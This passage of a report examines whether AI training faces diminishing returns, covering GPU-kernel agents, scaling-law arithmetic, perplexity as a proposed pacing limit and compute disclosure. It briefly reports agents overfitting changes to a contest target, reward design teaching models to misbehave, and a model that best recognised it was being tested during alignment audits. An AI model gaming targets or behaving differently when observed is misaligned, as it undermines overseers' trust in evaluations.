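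Tests of GPU code often use a weak baseline too. *LLM4LLM* (2026) compares several kernel-writing systems with plain PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models. One of them, KernelBlaster, averaged a 10.2-fold speed-up on an H100, but a few very large gains raised that average. Its geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme results, was 2.6-fold. A leading developer would not see even the smaller gain, because its kernels are already much better than plain PyTorch's.

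Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, using 30 operations from Alibaba's working systems, weighted by how much chip time they used. The best of six general-purpose agents, GPT-5.5, reached only 10.7% of the hardware's limit, and none beat the company's own kernels on the typical operation. The agents had to use an unfamiliar programming language, so the result probably understates their ability. But an agent that Yang and colleagues gave reference code and expert notes beat the hand-tuned kernels on two attention operations. All of this work was for serving models rather than training them.

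By November 2026, an agent could slightly improve on the best available attention code. KernelSeek, the system in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), wrote kernels that were 1.10 times as fast as the fastest alternative on Hopper chips such as the H100 and 1.07 times as fast on Blackwell. NVIDIA's library was still faster in some common cases. These kernels cover only attention in the forward pass, so they would speed up a whole training step by much less than 7–10%.

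A large gain in one kernel can translate into a small gain across a full training run. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time. The agent also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Gains of this size are valuable at scale, since 1% of $10 billion of chips is $100 million. The agent also cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

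Agents can tune the training method as well as the code. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each in computing and model use to improve a March 2026 record in the NanoGPT training-speed contest. After repeated checks, Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the two oldest models had produced no speed-up. At the rate METR estimates for people, the 1.5% gain would have cost about $3,750. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50–60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, because some of their changes were too closely fitted to the contest's target.

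Newer models did much better from an easier starting point. Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts with 18 models on a related contest that counts training steps instead of time. Claude Fable 5 cut the steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. None of the models had internet access, and none found a fundamentally new method. The best models tested ideas more carefully than the others and retried failed ones after other parts of the training recipe had changed.

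Such results have not yet transformed research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Anthropic stopped using its automated speed-up tests to judge new models because recent ones had passed the best human scores. But in September 2026 it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI research that it could attribute to AI. METR tested Anthropic's newest model before release and found it especially strong on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT contest, but suspected that Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. The model was still weaker than experts at open-ended research, where feedback is slower and more expensive.

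If agents replace much of the labour in efficiency work, the money for it will go mainly into computing for experiments. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost in most of METR's agent runs, although METR thinks a better set-up would have used fewer experiments. A developer short of chips would then have to choose between testing ways to speed up its training and doing the training itself.

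## Measurements that would show diminishing returns

Whether the next dollar should go to chips, engineers or AI agents depends on how much each still adds. People who say that returns are diminishing may mean that each added chip brings less throughput, that each added FLOP reduces prediction error by less, or that each added dollar buys less capability or economic value. A simple product connects the three:

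capability per dollar = FLOP per dollar × loss reduction per FLOP × capability gained per unit of loss reduction

Each term refers to the next dollar or FLOP, not the average so far, and any of them can fall while the others hold steady. When CoreWeave went from 4,096 to 8,192 chips, its scaling efficiency was 76%, so its return on chips was falling. That test can't show whether larger runs bring smaller improvements in the model, because every entry trains only to the same fixed quality. In SemiAnalysis's weak-scaling tests, MFU barely changed between 64 and 2,048 chips, but each extra operation in a larger run would still have reduced the loss by less.

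GPT-4.5 is the closest example of a falling return on dollars alone. It predicted text better than GPT-4o, but OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token and 15 times as much per output token, and stopped offering it to them within five months. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add capability without improving how well a model predicts ordinary text.

### What a scaling law predicts

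The scaling laws that researchers fit to training runs usually have this form:

loss = irreducible loss + a × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and a and α are constants that depend on the method and the data. The irreducible loss is the error that no model can remove, and the rest of the loss is reducible. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues made such curves widely known in 2020, with a compute exponent of about 0.05. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) credits their work with making growth predictable and points out that the same curves imply diminishing returns.

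If α is 0.05, doubling compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, which is a cut of about 3.4%.

| Increase in training compute | Reducible loss that remains |
|---|---|
| 2× | 96.6% |
| 10× | 89.1% |
| 100× | 79.4% |
| 1,000× | 70.8% |
| 1,000,000× | 50.1% |

These returns are poor and steadily diminish. After compute has grown tenfold, an extra FLOP reduces the loss by only about an eleventh as much as before. But each doubling of compute still cuts the loss by 3.4% at any scale, so there is no wall. At a wall, the largest runs would end with a higher loss than the curve fitted to smaller runs predicts, and the gap would widen as runs got larger.

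Plotting total loss can make progress appear to have stalled even when the scaling law holds exactly. If the irreducible loss is 1.9 and the reducible loss is 0.5, doubling compute lowers the total from 2.40 to 2.383, or 0.7%. A large run can also have a higher loss than the law predicts because its settings were bad or it repeated too much text, so one disappointing model is not enough to show that scaling has stopped working.

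The compute needed to reduce loss depends heavily on the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer. At that value, doubling compute cuts the reducible loss by 6.2%, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute, compared with about a million times at an exponent of 0.05.

### Why small changes in loss can matter

A long task consists of many steps, and one mistake can spoil it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) works out what this implies for a model that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error. The number of steps it can complete with success rate s is:

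task length = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% the length is 138 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. A rise from 99% to 99.5% would look negligible on a short test, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete at the same success rate.

In the comparison by Whitfill and colleagues, doubling training compute increased the length of tasks that models could complete by about 37%. By the formula, that would require 27% fewer errors per step, far more than the 3.4% cut in reducible loss. One likely reason for the gap is that loss averages over every token, including many easy ones, while success on a task can depend on a few hard ones. The arithmetic is crude, since real agents notice and repair some mistakes, but it shows why a loss curve that looks flat is weak evidence that models have stopped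 becoming more useful.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so an average loss (log-perplexity) of 0.91 is a perplexity of about 2.5. A model with that perplexity is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on "common limits" and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes a passage that predicts further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

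OpenAI measured 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

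The chart plots loss against release date, not compute, so its apparent acceleration does not rule out diminishing returns to compute. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and used computing capacity it already had. If so, the acceleration combines better algorithms with delayed scaling, and the return per FLOP could have stayed the same throughout. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the test text is small.

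Nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's codebase either, so it is hard to convert the improvement into compute. GPT-4's loss was 0.91, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 0.761. If α were 0.05 and the irreducible loss were zero, achieving that reduction through compute alone would take 36 times as much compute. If the irreducible loss were 0.5, it would take about 8,400 times as much.

### Anthropic's figures and objections

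Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. In his post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The figures below come from a Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

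| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

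The two companies measured loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

Kaplan objects mainly that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed while the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was the weaker model. A developer that judged returns by loss alone would have stopped funding the reasoning models and kept funding GPT-4.5.

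He also expects developers to find ways around a limit. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company could make its figure look worse at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that it may be unclear what counts as cheating, for instance if a company starts training models to predict several tokens at once. They still favour the proposal. This problem matters much less for measuring returns, because developers have no reason to distort a figure that isn't used to limit them.

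The remaining objection is about safety. Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining would lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour in automated audits. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the best-scoring model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

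In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov finds that across 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. About half of the progress would therefore not show up in the loss (95% range 35–75%). The share could be quite different at the closed laboratories.

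Comparing companies requires another correction, because their software splits text differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict. The remedy is to divide by a unit that doesn't depend on the software:

loss per byte = loss per token ÷ average bytes per token

A model with a loss of 1.0 per token and four bytes per token predicts text as well as one with a loss of 0.75 per token and three bytes per token, because both have a loss of 0.25 per byte. Ivanov made this kind of correction for token length. Developers would also have to test on the same text, which a third party could collect after all the models had finished training.

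### Benchmarks, indices and task length

Benchmarks measure the abilities people want, but any single benchmark soon stops being informative. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4.1 then reached only 90.2%. This smaller gain does not by itself show sharply diminishing returns, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which keeps honest scores from going much above 93%.

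An index combines many benchmarks, so harder tests can still measure progress once models score near the maximum on easier ones. Epoch AI also combines its index with data on training compute to estimate how much progress came from compute and how much from better software. However, the gap between two scores depends on the index's statistical model, so ten points today may not represent the same gain in ability as ten points in 2023.

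Task length has a more natural unit, since two hours of work is twice as much as one. But METR measures it mainly on software tasks, and two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in value. Such abilities are also harder to predict from compute than loss is. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers still know little about how performance scales on tasks where a model has to produce something, such as a book or a piece of research.

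Measures of progress have sometimes disagreed. The growth rate of Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in April 2024, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, while loss per byte for OpenAI's models was almost flat. In 2026 the loss fell much faster, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the index, according to 机器之心. A claim of diminishing returns is therefore more convincing if loss per byte, a capabilities index and task length all support it.

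### Four measurements that would separate the causes

Even a reliable measure of progress can show only that returns are falling, not why. Four kinds of evidence would narrow down the cause. As before, the limiting factor is whichever one would add the most progress per dollar if improved.

| Measurement | Result that points to spending | Result that points to utilisation | Result that points to hardware access | Result that points to algorithms |
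|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full records of successive runs | Useful compute grows as fast as the budget, and models improve as predicted | MFU or goodput falls as runs grow | Chips the developer has paid for are not yet running | Larger runs do worse than the scaling law predicts |
| R&D compute split by use | Good experiments wait because the budget has run out | Experiments use most of the chip time at low MFU | Experiments wait although the money for chips is there | Experiments run promptly, but few improve the next model |
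| Trial with equal budgets | The team that buys more chip time does best | The team that tunes the software does best | The team buying chips can't get them in time | The team that changes the training method does best |
| Old and new methods at several scales | New methods help more in larger runs, which the developer can't afford | New methods save operations but not chip-hours | New methods help more in larger runs, but there are no chips to buy | New methods save the same share of compute at every scale |

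For each run, a developer would report the chip type, chip-hours, number format, MFU with its counting rule, goodput, token count and active parameter count. Several of these figures can be calculated from the others, so an error or exaggeration would show up, as in the earlier check on Beam. TFU, which is measured from the chips' own counters, provides a separate check. The report should also include the share of purchased chips in service, because the same shortfall can have different causes.

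Suppose a developer buys four times as much peak throughput but gets only 3.2 times as much useful compute. The share of its chips in service may have fallen from 95% to 76%, in which case it needs more power or parts, or that share may have stayed the same while MFU fell from 25% to 20%, in which case it needs engineers to raise MFU. Someone who saw only the budget and the finished model could not tell which had happened, and might wrongly attribute the shortfall to the scaling law in either case.

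### Splitting research compute by use

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research on new capabilities and 19% to serve customers, while 7% is idle. They intend the disclosures as a step towards slowing AI development, but the disclosures would also help to locate wasted compute.

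The research category would need to be divided further into final runs, experiments and the generation of training data, with an average MFU and waiting time for each. A large share for experiments doesn't prove that a company is inefficient. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the leaders can copy what works, so they should need fewer experiments and use more of their research compute for final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. A low share for experiments could mean that a company is efficient or that it relies on others' discoveries.

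### Trials with equal budgets

In the most direct test, several teams would get the same model, starting software and budget. Some would spend the money on chip time, some on engineers who tune the software, and some on research into a better method. Assigning teams to these options at random would keep the best engineers from ending up in one group. Each team's budget would have to cover salaries, failed attempts and test runs.

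The teams should compete on the time or cost of reaching a fixed score, not on final loss. A 10% gain in useful compute lowers the reducible loss by only about 0.5% when α is 0.05, and random differences between runs could hide a change that small. The same gain shortens the run by 9%, which is easy to measure. Repeating the trial with different random seeds would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

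A single run would still undervalue software, because the developer can use it again. The trial should therefore report a break-even point:

runs needed to break even = cost of the efficiency work ÷ saving per run

If tuning costs $1 million and saves 10% on each $5 million run, it pays for itself after two runs. The trial would also have to cover two or more cluster sizes, because a fix for communication between thousands of GPUs does not help a run on eight GPUs.

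### Comparing methods at several scales

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han compared old and new methods at small scale by training models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other. They had to judge the models by benchmark scores because loss isn't a fair measure when the training text changes.

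Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26. They warn that careful data filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well. They also argue that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable. An efficiency ratio from small runs can't measure that benefit.

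Extending the comparison would be affordable up to a point. At 40% MFU, a run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 70,000 H100-hours, or $140,000 at $2 an hour. Training old and new models on both old and new data, three times per combination, would take 12 runs and cost about $1.7 million. Older methods may also need retuning at each size, or the comparison will overstate the advantage of the new ones. The same 12 runs at 10^26 FLOP each would cost about $1.7 billion, so at that size researchers would have to rely on developers' records.

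Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less, according to 机器之心. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40% MFU, which is a tenth of the number of GPUs in Anthropic's deal with SpaceX.

Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, and thinks a developer could stay among the leaders without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run. This suggests that progress depends more on algorithms than on the size of the final run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Developers could therefore be severely short of chips even if their final runs are small.

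### What developers disclose, and to whom

Outsiders can see some of these measurements, but rarely for the same model. DeepSeek and Reflection have published chip-hours and enough detail to calculate MFU. OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss curves without the training compute for each point, so outsiders can't calculate their loss reduction per FLOP. Denain and Wu say they can't study more companies because they lack reliable spending data, and that their best source has been documents from stock-market listings.

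The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document the computing resources they used for training, for example as a number of operations, along with training time and energy use. Companies must give this information to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, and officials must protect trade secrets. The public receives only a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model counts as a systemic risk.

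The Act presumes such a risk above 10^25 FLOP, and companies must notify the European Commission when a model reaches that level. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is at roughly 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple rule, and including attention could put it above the threshold. The Act does not specifically require companies to report MFU, goodput or all the compute they use for experiments. An official who obtained the number of operations, the type of chip and the chip-hours could still calculate a run's average utilisation, as outsiders have done for DeepSeek-V3.

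California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify the most advanced models. McCandlish says most 2026 Claude models fall below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Companies have commercial reasons to withhold the rest. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing perplexity shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Adding training compute would reveal how efficient its methods are, and adding chip-hours and prices would show customers and suppliers its costs. A low MFU can also embarrass a company, as xAI found. Some companies may not have the figures at all. NVIDIA lacked them for most of the work on the clusters that Pedersen and colleagues reviewed.

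Auditors could avoid part of this problem by inspecting the full records and publishing only ratios, such as useful compute per dollar compared with the company's previous run. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Their job is to assess safety, but the same access would let them check chip-hours, MFU and loss for unreleased models.
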